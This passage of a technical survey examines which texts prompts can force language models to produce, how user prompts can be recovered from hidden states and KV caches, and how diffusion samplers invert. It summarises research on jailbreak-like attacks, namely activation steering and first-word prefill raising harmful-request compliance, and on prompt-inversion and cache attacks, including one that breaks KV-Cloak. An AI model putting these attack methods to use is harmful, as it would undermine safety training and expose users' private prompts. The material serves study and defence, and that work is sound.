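Some arrangements of token vectors prevent a token from ever scoring higher than all the others, even without a final normalisation. If we add a fourth token, D = (0, 0), to the example with β set to zero, D always scores 0. The other three scores add up to zero, so at least one of them is 0 or more, and D never scores higher than all of them. The same is true of any token whose vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors (that is, lies in their convex hull). Its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so it cannot exceed the highest of them.

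Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, looked for such tokens in 150 public models. For each token, they started from its own vector, as in Jiang and Haghtalab's argument. If another token scored highest, they reflected the vector across the boundary between the two tokens' regions and tried again, up to 2,500 times. If the token still had not scored highest, they used linear programming, which either finds a vector that gives it the highest score or proves that none exists within the limits of the search.

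Grivas and colleagues found that all seven language models they tested, including GPT-2, could rank any token first. On average the search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token, so a token's own direction, or one close to it, was usually enough. Of the 143 translation models, 13 had tokens that could never rank first, most of them rare fragments such as single characters and garbled Unicode. Unreachable tokens are uncommon even in large vocabularies, because in a high-dimensional space many token vectors can be corners of their convex hull. With 10,000 random token vectors, Grivas and colleagues expected no unreachable tokens once the vectors had more than about 30 entries.

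Their search accepted any vector with entries between −100 and 100, whether or not a final normalisation could produce it. This makes no difference in a model with a final RMSNorm and no β or output bias, because normalised vectors can point in every direction and only the direction determines which token scores highest. In GPT-2, the mean subtraction and β rule out some directions, so the result does not prove that every token can score highest in the complete model. Jiang and Haghtalab's searches over free embeddings, which succeeded for sentences of randomly chosen GPT-2 tokens, suggest that most can.

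A developer could not rely on such gaps for safety, since the tokens in them are mostly useless fragments. A customer may also be able to identify these tokens from the model's scores, without access to its weights, as *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes.

### When outputs become inputs

If every token can have the highest logit, someone who controls the embedding at every position can make the model's greedy choices form any sentence, one token per position. During text generation, though, that person controls only the prompt, and the model's own outputs fill the later positions.

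Jiang and Haghtalab's Theorem B.3 shows that surjectivity fails in one version of this process. In this version, the model takes a prompt of n vectors and produces the hidden state b₁ at the last position. The software then appends b₁ itself to the input, and the model produces b₂ at the new position. For any weights, there are pairs (b₁, b₂) that no prompt of any length can produce.

The proof uses the same bound as Theorem 3.1. Attention and the MLP both receive normalised vectors, so each block moves the vector at each position by a limited amount, whatever the other positions contain and however many there are. Adding up these limits over all the blocks gives a number C for the whole stack. In the second step, b₁ goes in and b₂ comes out at the same position, so

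‖b₂ − b₁‖ ≤ C.

No prompt can produce a pair in which b₁ is zero and b₂ is longer than C. In a longer sequence, each output lies within C of the previous one.

The obstacle is that the prompt can influence the second output only through attention, whose contribution is bounded, and through b₁. The prompt has enough adjustable numbers, since 100 vectors have 50 times as many entries as the two outputs together. In a robot controller, a new observation enters at every step, so someone who controls the observations can again freely choose a vector for each output.

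Deployed language models feed back the embedding e of the chosen token rather than b₁, so the next hidden state lies within C of e. This limits the hidden states but doesn't imply that any text is out of reach, because the final normalisation discards length. If C is larger than the length of e, the ball of radius C around e contains vectors that point in every direction. Jiang and Haghtalab call the failure of surjectivity in this setting "arguably reassuring", but Theorem B.3 only excludes pairs of hidden vectors in a loop that ordinary chatbots do not run, and it doesn't rule out any particular sentence.

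### Counting prompts and texts

For typed prompts there is a simple limit. Under greedy decoding each prompt leads to exactly one continuation, so the model cannot produce more continuations than there are prompts. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are V^k prompts of k tokens and V^t possible outputs of t tokens. Prompts of length k can therefore reach at most a fraction

V^k / V^t = V^(k − t)

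of the outputs. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens give about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens and 10^94 outputs of twenty. Ten-token prompts reach at most about 1 in 10^47 of those outputs. Including all shorter prompts raises the limit by about 0.002%.

This proves that GPT-2 is not surjective from short prompts to longer texts, but the limit offers little protection. Nearly all twenty-token sequences are gibberish. If each token in a sensible text has about ten plausible choices, there are about 10^20 sensible twenty-token texts, and 10^47 prompts are more than enough to cover them. The limit also disappears once the prompt is at least as long as the output. A request to repeat a given passage contains the passage, so the prompt is always longer than the output.

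An attacker rarely needs one exact wording either. Many texts can convey the same harmful instructions, and the count does not show whether any of them is reachable.

Prompts are also too few to produce most hidden states. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studies activation steering, a white-box method that changes how a model behaves by adding a chosen vector to its hidden states. The paper proves that, under its assumptions about the weights, a steered state has probability zero of exactly matching a state that some prompt produces. The theorem covers steering vectors computed in the usual way, by subtracting the average state for one set of prompts from the average for another.

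An exact match is more than a prompt needs to produce the same token, because many nearby hidden states lead to that token. The theorem doesn't cover approximate matches, and other experiments by Mishra and colleagues show that prompts can have much the same effect as steering without reproducing its hidden states. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, steering raised the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse from 16% to 98%, and an attack that fixed only the first word of the reply raised it to 96%. These rates come from matching phrases in the replies, which is a crude test. In a separate experiment, the researchers filled the prompt with examples of harmful answers. As they added more, the attack began to succeed, but the hidden states moved further from the steered ones.

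One model, which its developers had trained to resist changes to its hidden states, refused every request under the first-word attack but complied with 91% under steering. The success of a white-box attack therefore does not show that a text-only attack will work. Even if no prompt produces a particular hidden state, some prompt may still produce the text that results from it.

### Reachable texts and merely possible ones

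The counting limit assumes greedy decoding. If the software samples tokens at random, one prompt can lead to any text, because softmax never gives a token zero probability. This property is called *full support*. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that full support does not imply surjectivity under greedy decoding. For instance, greedy decoding never picks token D in the earlier example, although random sampling picks it about 16% of the time when the normalised state is (√2, 0).

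For a model with a final normalisation, full support has a slightly stronger form. The scores cannot grow without limit, so the gap between any two of them has a maximum, and every token's probability stays above some fixed minimum for all prompts. Safety training can make that minimum extremely small but not zero. (Software can still make it zero, by discarding unlikely tokens before it samples.)

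Random sampling makes every text possible, but a text with a tiny probability is of little use to an attacker. We can extend the counting argument to cover this. For any one prompt, the probabilities of all twenty-token texts add up to 1, so at most a million texts can have a probability of one in a million or more. This means that at most 10^53 of the 10^94 texts, or about 1 in 10^41, are likely enough to appear in a million attempts for at least one of the 10^47 short prompts.

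### Searching for a prompt that forces a token

The counting argument gives only an upper limit, so researchers have to search for prompts to learn what they can actually achieve. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) framed the problem using control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. They held a passage of text fixed and placed up to k tokens in front of it. An output belongs to the passage's *reachable set* if some choice of those tokens makes the model produce it under greedy decoding.

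The experiments used automated searches for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B or Llama-7B output a single requested token after a fixed passage from Wikipedia.

| Target token | Share for which the search found a prompt |
|---|---|
| The word or word piece that actually came next, for 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens | Over 97% for each model |
| Each of the 75 tokens the model rated most likely, for 25 passages | At least 85% for each model |
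| Tokens drawn evenly from the whole ranking, from most to least likely | 46% for Falcon-7B |

Adding four or fewer tokens to the prompt turned some of a model's least likely next tokens into its most likely one. Among the targets in the last row that the search reached, the number of prompt tokens needed had little relation to the target's initial probability. A token with a low initial probability is therefore not necessarily hard to force.

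These percentages are lower bounds. Each success proves that a prompt exists, but a failure may only mean that the search missed it. The counting limit cannot explain the 54% failure rate in the last row, since there are vastly more ten-token prompts than single tokens. Those targets may need longer prompts, or a better search might have found prompts for them.

Proving that an output is unreachable requires a different kind of argument, which Bhargava and colleagues give for a single attention layer. At each position of the fixed passage, the layer's output is a weighted average of contributions from the passage and from the k added vectors. If the passage's contribution has a component at right angles to the target, the added vectors must cancel it. When their length is limited, each can cancel only a limited amount, so k of them can cancel at most k times that amount. If that is not enough,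 no choice of k vectors produces the target. As the 2026 survey *When control meets large language models* notes, this upper bound weakens as the prompt gets longer. It also covers only one attention layer, not a complete model, so a wide range of outputs have been neither reached by search nor proved unreachable.

Longer outputs are harder to force. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) compared the number of possible inputs with the number of possible outputs, as in the counting argument, and then measured how many prompt tokens it took to force an exact continuation. In a model with 70 million parameters, it took about eight prompt tokens per output token, so an exact twenty-token sentence would take about 160. By counting alone, one prompt token per output token might have been enough. Fort used a simple search that substituted one token at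 a time, so here too a better search might need fewer tokens.

### Testing what ordinary requests can reach

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, examined properties of the output, such as a text's formality or the number of objects in a picture, rather than exact wording. It also sampled requests at random instead of searching for special prompts, which allowed a statistical guarantee on the result.

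A property such as formality can vary continuously, but finitely many prompts can produce only finitely many values. The researchers therefore divided the scale into N bins and asked which bins a model could reach. Suppose that a randomly drawn request lands in a certain bin with probability at least p. The chance that m independent requests all miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing any of up to N such bins is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ, we need

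m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p).

Their Theorem 1 also requires at least N requests. With ten bins and p = δ = 0.05, 104 requests are enough. The guarantee does not depend on how the model works, so it applies to both language models and image generators.

They call a model *controllable* over a set of values if it can reach all of them from any opening prompt. In practice, they sampled opening prompts and kept only the bins that the model reached from every one. A second theorem gives the number of opening prompts to sample so that, with high probability, few of the kept bins are out of reach from more than a chosen share of opening prompts.

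Even simple properties proved hard to control. The researchers asked three language models with three to four billion parameters for stories at a requested level of formality, from 0 to 1, and after each attempt told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples, none of the three covered the whole range within five turns. With five examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. The feedback often led models to overshoot the target. Larger Qwen models did better, but even the 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for choosing levels at random.

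Results varied widely between tasks. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing even or odd numbers and strings of a requested length. When the researchers asked image generators for between 0 and 20 objects, the best was typically off by about 3.5. The image models were worse at placing an object in a requested part of the picture. Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is "fragile" and that researchers need to test it separately for each model and task.

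This is consistent with the high success rates that Bhargava and colleagues found. They searched for whatever tokens would force a given output, however strange, while *GenCtrl* measures how well a model responds to requests drawn from a distribution that the tester chooses. *GenCtrl* can therefore count a value as uncontrollable even though some prompt produces it. A manual check in *GenCtrl* found prompts for both the most formal and the least formal stories, yet no model covered the full range without examples.

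For safety testing, the researchers suggest that testers could sort outputs into two bins, safe and unsafe. If one request in a million from the chosen distribution produces an unsafe output, a test with the threshold p set to 0.05 will almost certainly miss it. Lowering p to one in a million, with δ still at 0.05, raises the number of requests to about 3.7 million. Even that test offers no guarantee about a jailbreak prompt that its distribution would almost never generate.

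## Recovering a prompt from hidden states

Working out what a user typed from a model's hidden states requires a left inverse, which exists only if different prompts lead to different states. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that they almost always do in GPT-style models, and built an algorithm that recovers the text.

### Why two prompts almost never share a state

The theorem concerns the hidden state at the last position of a prompt. Take two different prompts, s and s′. Write θ for all the model's weights and r(s; θ) for the last state, and define

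h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The proof holds the prompts fixed and treats the weights θ as the variable. The prompts *collide*, meaning they lead to exactly the same state, when h(θ) = 0.

1. The function h is *real-analytic*, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials, exponentials and smooth activation functions such as GELU have this property, and so does LayerNorm when ε is above zero. Combining real-analytic functions gives another one, so the whole model qualifies.
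2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. (ReLU, which is zero for every negative number and then starts to rise, is not real-analytic.)
3. Some weights separate the two prompts, so h is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, we can switch off the blocks, which leaves only the last token's embedding and position vector. If they differ earlier, we can make one attention head look almost entirely at the first position where they differ.
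4. The weights that make these two prompts collide therefore have zero volume. Up to a given length there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and finitely many sets of zero volume still have zero volume when combined.

As a small example, suppose each token's embedding is a single number and the last state of a two-token prompt is the last embedding plus w times the first. The prompts "ab" and "ba" collide when e_b + w·e_a = e_a + w·e_b. This simplifies to (e_b − e_a)(1 − w) = 0, so they collide only if the two tokens have the same embedding or w is exactly 1. Someone could choose such weights by hand, but a random draw has zero probability of producing them.

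Gradient descent from a random start also has zero probability of moving a model into the colliding set, because the factor by which a training step stretches or shrinks volume is real-analytic and so almost never zero. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to every layer and to an idealised version of Adam, but not to training that clips gradients or rounds the weights.

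*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a similar proof for the model's next-token probabilities. These proofs do not apply to the finished reply, because many prompts can lead to the same text. A person who sees only the answer "Yes" cannot tell which prompt the user typed.

### Looking for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and a mixed collection of texts, ran them through six language models and compared the last states of about 5 billion pairs. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. Much of that growth probably comes from the vectors getting longer with depth, as von Strauss found in similar measurements.

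A second test appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states. For Gemma3-1B, this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision.

The tested prompts are still a tiny share of all possible prompts, and they may not be the hardest cases. Two prompts drawn at random differ in most of their tokens, and the second test changed only the last token. Neither test focused on long prompts that differ in one early word, where averaging over many positions could shrink the difference. Von Strauss found that the distance between states, divided by the number of differing tokens, shrinks as prompts get longer. But for unrelated prompts, the number of differing tokens grows with length, so we can't tell from this measure how much a single early word matters.

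### Recovering text one token at a time

The theorem guarantees that a state belongs to only one prompt but gives no way to find it. Trying every prompt is impractical because there are about 10^94 prompts of twenty GPT-2 tokens. Someone who has the model's weights and the hidden states at every position can instead recover the prompt one token at a time. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the first state depends only on the first token. They can identify that token by comparing the state with the one each vocabulary entry would produce. The second token is then the only unknown that affects the second state, so they can find it the same way, and so on through the prompt. Twenty tokens take at most 20 × 50,257 trials, or about a million.

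SIPIT, the algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues built on this principle, uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered every token of 100 twenty-token prompts from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour. Ten of the prompts consisted of random tokens, so success did not depend on predictable text.

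Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the released SIPIT code on 100 ten-token prompts. It recovered all of them exactly, at 0.65 seconds per token. Their own method searches over free embeddings and chooses a real token only at the end. It was much slower and recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly, or 97.5% with a longer search and more candidate tokens. Most errors involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. The method almost always recovered content words correctly.

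An attacker can also tell when such a recovery has gone wrong, because the recomputed states stop matching the leaked ones after one incorrect token. In these experiments, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for correct ones.

### When only the last state leaks

SIPIT needs the states at all positions. By the theorem, the last state alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. Other researchers have trained networks to guess the text instead, with much weaker results.

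*Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) trained an adapter that passes one hidden state to a second language model, which writes out the text. The method recovered about half the tokens of 16-token Wikipedia passages. It recovered a smaller share of longer passages, though the general meaning survived better than the wording.

Badger trained a decoder to recover 512-token inputs from the last state of a small transformer. When the transformer had learned to predict text, the decoder recovered 5.0% of the tokens, barely more than the 4.7% it recovered from an untrained one. When Badger instead trained the transformer to reproduce its input, a decoder recovered about a third of the tokens, so the method can extract text from a single state if the state stores the text in a form the decoder can read.

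Badger concludes that language models keep little information about their input in this state. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a decoder fails, missing information is not the cause. The two claims are compatible if "information" means something different in each. Injectivity requires only that different inputs produce different states, and the difference can be too small for any practical decoder to use.

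Even a rough reconstruction may expose a user. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack on Llama 3.2 1B running on a local device. The researchers estimated a single hidden state from physical signals and trained a network on 2.68 million examples to reconstruct the prompt's meaning from that state.

### What rounding changes

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, which real computers can't provide. A last state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, so it can take at most 2^65,536 values. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or about 17 bits per token, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible last states. Some of those prompts must share a last state, and the model accepts prompts more than thirty times as long. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar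 count to put an upper limit on how many different texts a model can generate.

This counting argument does not mean that ordinary prompts are safe from recovery. Most of the prompts that collide would be gibberish, and there are far fewer short prompts than possible states. The argument also does not apply to someone who has the states at all positions, because each additional token adds another state.

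Von Strauss tested whether different prompts produce identical hidden states in practice, using 100,000 texts and LLaMA-3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. At the models' normal 16-bit precision, no two prompts did. Rounding the computed states to 8 bits per entry caused no collisions either. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

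A theorem in the same work explains the pattern. If the two closest states are a distance m apart, any error smaller than m/2 leaves all the states distinct, because two points cannot meet if each moves less than half the distance between them. An error of m/2 can move the two closest states to their midpoint. With 4 bits, each entry has only about 16 possible values across the layer's range. A few unusually large entries set that range, so the steps between values are coarse for all the others.

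Rounding the weights changes the function that the model computes, but unlike rounding the states, it still lets the states take many closely spaced values. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit or 8-bit weights, and the smallest distances between states were larger than before rounding. SIPIT recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, taking about two minutes per prompt for Mistral and about nine for Llama.

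An attacker may also have to recompute the states at a different precision from the one the server used. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that switching between two common 16-bit formats shifted the states in TinyLlama-1.1B by 0.002 at the start of the model and 0.92 at the end. The shift at the end is larger than 0.62, the smallest final-layer distance among billions of pairs in Llama-3.1-8B. The models differ, and 0.62 is the worst case, so most tokens would probably remain identifiable. But the recomputed states would no longer match the leaked ones exactly, and recovery would not be guaranteed for every token.

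The theorem also does not cover models with components that are not real-analytic, such as the mixture-of-experts routing in gpt-oss, because its output can change discontinuously. Such models may well be injective on prompts, but this proof does not show it.

### Where hidden states leak

To avoid repeating work, a server stores a key vector and a value vector per layer for each token it has processed, both computed from that token's hidden state. This store, called the *KV cache*, can take up many gigabytes. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) points out that services often move it between machines or keep it in outside storage without encryption.

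Luo and colleagues considered an attack by an infrastructure provider with access to the cache and the model's weights. They tested 1,000 real chatbot conversations on seven models. With the correct weights and some preliminary measurements of the model, matching candidate tokens against the cache of a single layer recovered the prompts almost perfectly. When the attacker had only the base version of a fine-tuned model, the recovered text's similarity to the original (where 1 means identical) was 0.89 using the first layer but 0.26 using a middle layer. With the weights of an unrelated model, the attack failed completely. A cruder method, loading the cache into the model and instructing it to repeat the conversation, recovered the gist more often than the wording.

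Other systems send hidden states over a network on purpose. In *split inference*, the user's device runs the first few layers and a remote server runs the rest, so the text never leaves the device. Running more layers locally hardly protects the text. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that identified 84.7% of tokens in medical text from LLaMA-2-7B's states after layer 4 and 81.1% after layer 16. How much an attack recovers also depends on the kind of text. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) reports that one attack on GPT-2 recovered every token of clinical notes written from a template, but only about 65% of code and 63% of Wikipedia text.

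Some attacks need neither the states nor the weights. If a service shares cached work between customers, a request that begins like someone else's can reuse the existing cache. *CachePrune* (2026) explains how an ordinary customer can use this to test guesses about another person's prompt. Many systems reuse the cache only in blocks of 16 tokens, and Luo and colleagues note that the customer would therefore have to guess a whole block correctly. That is practically impossible for arbitrary text but easier if most of the block is a standard form.

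Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that the law should treat stored hidden states like the prompts they came from. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a model's weights are not personal data, because training turns texts into abstract patterns. That argument does not apply to hidden states, which the model computes from one user's words.

### Protecting the states

The simplest protection is to add random noise to the hidden states, but the model depends on the same information as the attacker. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* reports that with small amounts of noise, the attacker still identified 65% to 89% of tokens. Larger amounts made the model useless, raising its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 10–33 to 903–4,222. The paper proposes trained adapters instead and reports that they avoid both problems.

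Luo and colleagues designed KV-Cloak to scramble the cache in a way that the server can undo. It multiplies each block of cached vectors by secret matrices and shuffles the block's rows at random. With KV-Cloak in place, the researchers' own attacks reconstructed only noise, and the response time usually rose by less than 1%. They argued that an attacker would have too many possible shuffles to try, about 21 trillion for a block of 16 tokens.

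Yi, Cheng and colleagues broke this protection in *When Shuffling Fails* (November 2026). Shuffling 16 identical rows changes nothing, so a block that repeats one token has only 16 distinguishable versions, which differ in the position of a marker that KV-Cloak adds. The attacker calibrates the attack by submitting requests that produce such blocks, which reveal the secret matrices. With these matrices, Yi and colleagues recovered all the tokens in each block for 3,000 real user prompts, though not their order. A language model then arranged the tokens of 602 prompts into text with an average similarity of 0.947 to the originals. The attacker must be able to read the cache and submit requests that the server protects with the same secrets as the victim's. When the researchers replaced the secrets, recovery fell to 0.4% until they repeated the calibration.

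Yi and colleagues propose encrypting the cache instead, and their system, VeilKV, preserved the model's outputs in a working server. Luo and colleagues had dismissed full encryption as too slow for caches of this size. Encryption also protects the data only in storage and in transit, because the machine running the model has to decrypt it. Homomorphic encryption would let the server compute on data it cannot read, but *LLM-Redactor* (2026) puts it at 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary computation for a full language model. A service whose customers share a cache can give each of them a separate one, but it then has to repeat much of the computation that sharing saves.

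### How a model can be both injective and surjective

Jiang and Haghtalab proved that a stack of transformer blocks can produce every sequence of hidden states, and such a stack can also map different inputs to the same output. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts give different states. Both can be true of the same model because the first theorem allows any vectors as inputs, while the second covers only finitely many token sequences.

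The one-number layer g(x) = x − 3x/√(x² + 1), for example, is surjective but not injective on the number line. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings 0, 2 and 4. Their outputs are 0, about −0.68 and about 1.09. On this vocabulary the layer is injective, and an eavesdropper who sees −0.68 knows that the token's embedding was 2. The inputs 0.38 and −3.57 also give about −0.68, but no token has those embeddings, so a user cannot enter them. The layer is also no longer surjective, because three tokens can produce only three outputs.

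Słowikowski and Majewski may have encountered the same folding in GPT-2. At some positions, their search ended at a free embedding that produced nearly the right state but was closer to the wrong token. They attribute this to regions of the embedding space where the state hardly changes, so it doesn't prove an exact collision.

Prompt recovery threatens the privacy of what users type, while surjectivity concerns who can control what a model produces. An algorithm for recovering prompts does not solve the problem of finding an input that produces a chosen state, or vice versa. SIPIT would almost certainly find no matching tokens for a freely chosen sequence of hidden states, because almost no such sequence comes from a prompt. And if an attacker finds an input embedding that produces a chosen state, without restricting the search to real tokens, that embedding need not reveal anything about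 what a user typed.

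## Running a diffusion sampler backwards

*Diffusion inversion* means computing starting noise that a deterministic sampler turns into a given image. People mostly use it to edit photographs. They recover the noise for a photo, then generate again from that noise with a changed prompt. Inversion is also a practical way to test whether a model can produce a particular picture.

### Why exact paths never merge

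Suppose first that software could follow dx/dt = v(x, t) exactly, with t running from 0 (noise) to 1 (image). The velocity v is *Lipschitz* if there is a number L such that

‖v(x, t) − v(y, t)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

for every pair of vectors x and y and every time t. The distance between two paths then changes at a rate of at most L times that distance. Two paths that start a distance D apart end at least D/e^L apart, so they never meet, and different noise vectors give different images.

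We can also start from any image and follow the equation back to t = 0. The velocity grows at most in proportion to the distance from the origin, so the path stays bounded. Every image therefore comes from exactly one starting noise, which makes the exact process both injective and surjective.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2024) call the Lipschitz condition a common assumption in diffusion-model research and use it in *BELM* to prove that each path is unique. The ideal velocity can violate this condition. If the training set were a single picture a, the ideal velocity would be (a − x)/(1 − t), and its L would be 1/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1. This velocity sends every noise vector to a, so a network that reproduced it perfectly could make only that picture. Trained networks compute smoother functions, but L may still be large when t is near 1.

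### One step of a real sampler

An Euler step of length h replaces x with x + h·v(x, t). If v is continuous and has length at most M, each step is surjective by the lemma on adding a bounded term to an invertible linear map, and so is a chain of such steps. The step lengths add up to 1, so any starting noise that produces a given image lies within distance M of it.

The DDIM sampler describes a noisy picture as α times the image plus σ times noise, and its network ε estimates the noise. It counts its steps down from N (noise) to 0 (image):

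xᵢ₋₁ = r·xᵢ − c·ε(xᵢ), where r = αᵢ₋₁/αᵢ and c = r·σᵢ − σᵢ₋₁

This is again an invertible linear term plus a network term, so the lemma covers it if ε is bounded.

Injectivity depends on the step length. Suppose an Euler step maps x and x′ to the same vector. Then x − x′ equals h(v(x′, t) − v(x, t)), whose length is at most hL‖x − x′‖. If hL is below 1, x must equal x′. The step is then also surjective, even if v is unbounded, by Furuya and colleagues' result on contractions. For DDIM, the corresponding condition is cL < r.

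A one-dimensional example shows that a step can be surjective without being injective. Let v(x) be −x between −10 and 10, −10 for larger x, and 10 for smaller x. A single step with h = 1 sends everything between −10 and 10 to 0, any larger x to x − 10, and any smaller x to x + 10. Every output therefore has a pre-image, but 0 has many. The only pre-image of 2 is 12, and a standard normal draw is 12 or more less than once in 10^32 draws. With h = 0.5, the step is also injective, and the pre-image of 2 is 4.

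### Where the bound comes from

Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that deterministic diffusion models are almost always surjective from noise to output, because the network typically begins with a normalisation layer. In U-Nets this layer is GroupNorm, which normalises groups of channels across the picture, and in transformers it is LayerNorm.

This reason is not sufficient, because Theorem 3.1 requires that f receive x only in normalised form. A diffusion transformer first turns patches of the picture into vectors, and each block then adds its result to the unnormalised vectors, so the size of x bypasses the normalisation in every block. A U-Net, which shrinks the picture through a series of layers and then enlarges it, begins with a convolution and has skip paths that carry early results straight to late layers. If nothing further happened to these values, v could grow with x and even cancel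 it.

In the standard designs, the last normalisation provides the bound instead. DiT, the diffusion transformer that many later models build on, ends with a LayerNorm, a rescaling that depends on the time and the prompt, and a matrix multiplication. The U-Net in Stable Diffusion ends with a GroupNorm, a smooth activation function and a convolution. For a given time and prompt, the normalised values are bounded, and the remaining operations keep them bounded. The conclusion therefore holds for these networks with every weight setting, not just almost every one. A design without a final normalisation would need a separate argument.

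Whether every output is reachable also depends on what the network predicts. If it estimates the noise or the velocity, the sampler's last step still contains a multiple of x. Some models estimate the clean image directly, and their last step outputs that estimate. If the estimate is bounded, no starting noise can produce a vector outside the bound. Such a sampler may still produce every picture with valid brightness values, but the lemma does not prove it.

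Most text-to-image systems also use *classifier-free guidance*, which strengthens the influence of the prompt. The software runs the network with and without the prompt and combines the two estimates as

g·ε(x, prompt) + (1 − g)·ε(x, no prompt),

where g is the guidance weight. The combination is still bounded, so guidance preserves surjectivity. But for g = 3 it can make the Lipschitz constant up to five times as large, so the sampler may need shorter steps to remain injective.

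### A sampler that halves its noise

The inverse has a simple formula if the data are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, written N(0, s²). Suppose training mixes noise and data along straight lines, so that x(t) = (1 − t)·noise + t·data. At time t, the mixture has standard deviation

S(t) = √((1 − t)² + t²s²),

and the ideal velocity is x·S′(t)/S(t), where S′ is the rate at which S changes. Along each path, x/S(t) stays constant. S goes from 1 to s, so the exact sampler multiplies its noise by s. With s = 0.5, the output 2 needs the noise 4. A random generator produces a number at least that far from zero about once in 16,000 draws, and data at least as extreme as 2 are equally rare.

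The noise needed to produce a given output depends on the number of steps. Four equal Euler steps multiply the noise by about 0.34, so an output of 2 needs a starting value of 5.87. Two steps multiply it by 0.2, so the same output needs 10. A single step sends every number to 0, because the ideal velocity at t = 0 is −x. This does not contradict the lemma, because that velocity is unbounded.

In high dimensions, almost all random noise vectors have nearly the same length. Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes a 512 by 512 picture from a latent of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, and noise of that size has a typical length of √16,384 = 128. *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites a bound on how much the length varies. In d dimensions, the fraction of draws whose length differs from √(d − 1) by more than c is at most (4/c²)e^(−c²/4). With c =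 10, fewer than one draw in a trillion has a length outside the range from 118 to 138.

Suppose the exact sampler halves each of the 16,384 numbers. A latent of all ones then comes from noise of all twos, which has length 256. The probability of drawing noise that long is less than 1 in 10^5741. A latent of all zeros comes from noise of all zeros, where the probability density is highest, but so little volume lies nearby that the chance of drawing a vector shorter than 64 is below 1 in 10^2263. A person who can set the noise can produce either latent immediately, while random generation would practically never produce anything close to them.

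A noise vector can have a typical length and still be atypical. For example, a vector of 16,384 ones has the typical length of 128 but none of the variation of random noise.

### Latents, prompts and later noise

For a latent diffusion model, the surjectivity result applies to latents rather than pictures. SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, generates a latent of 65,536 numbers, and its decoder expands this into a picture of about 3.1 million numbers. A decoder built from ordinary network layers cannot fill a space with more dimensions than its input has, so the pictures it can produce exactly have zero volume in the space of all pictures of that size.

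Many other pictures have a close match among the decoder's outputs. When Wang and colleagues passed 10,000 photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder and decoder, without any diffusion, the mean squared error was 0.004 on a brightness scale from −1 to 1, or a typical error of about 8 levels out of 255. This process blurs fine detail but rarely changes what a picture shows.

The result also assumes that the prompt, the guidance weight and the number of steps are fixed. Each combination of these settings defines its own surjective function from noise to latents. Even with the prompt "a bowl of fruit", then, for any other picture there is some starting noise that produces its latent, provided that the user can set the noise. Surjectivity does not establish whether that prompt will ever produce the other picture from randomly drawn noise.

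If a sampler adds fresh noise along the way, its output depends on more than its starting noise, so it has no single inverse. *There and Back Again* (Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja, 2024) gives a formula in which a setting η scales the fresh noise. Setting η = 1 gives the original random sampler, and setting η = 0 removes the fresh noise, which gives DDIM.

If the user also chooses the later noise, the sampler becomes a function again, with a much larger input. In a 50-step run, the user controls the starting vector and 49 later noise vectors, since the last step normally adds no noise. To reach a given image, we find a vector that the last step turns into that image, then choose the noise in the second-to-last step so that it produces that vector. This works from any starting noise, so every image has infinitely many pre-images. The required noise may be far larger than a random generator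 would supply.

### Computing the starting noise

To run a DDIM step backwards, we know xᵢ₋₁ and want xᵢ. Rearranging the update gives

xᵢ = (xᵢ₋₁ + c·ε(xᵢ)) / r,

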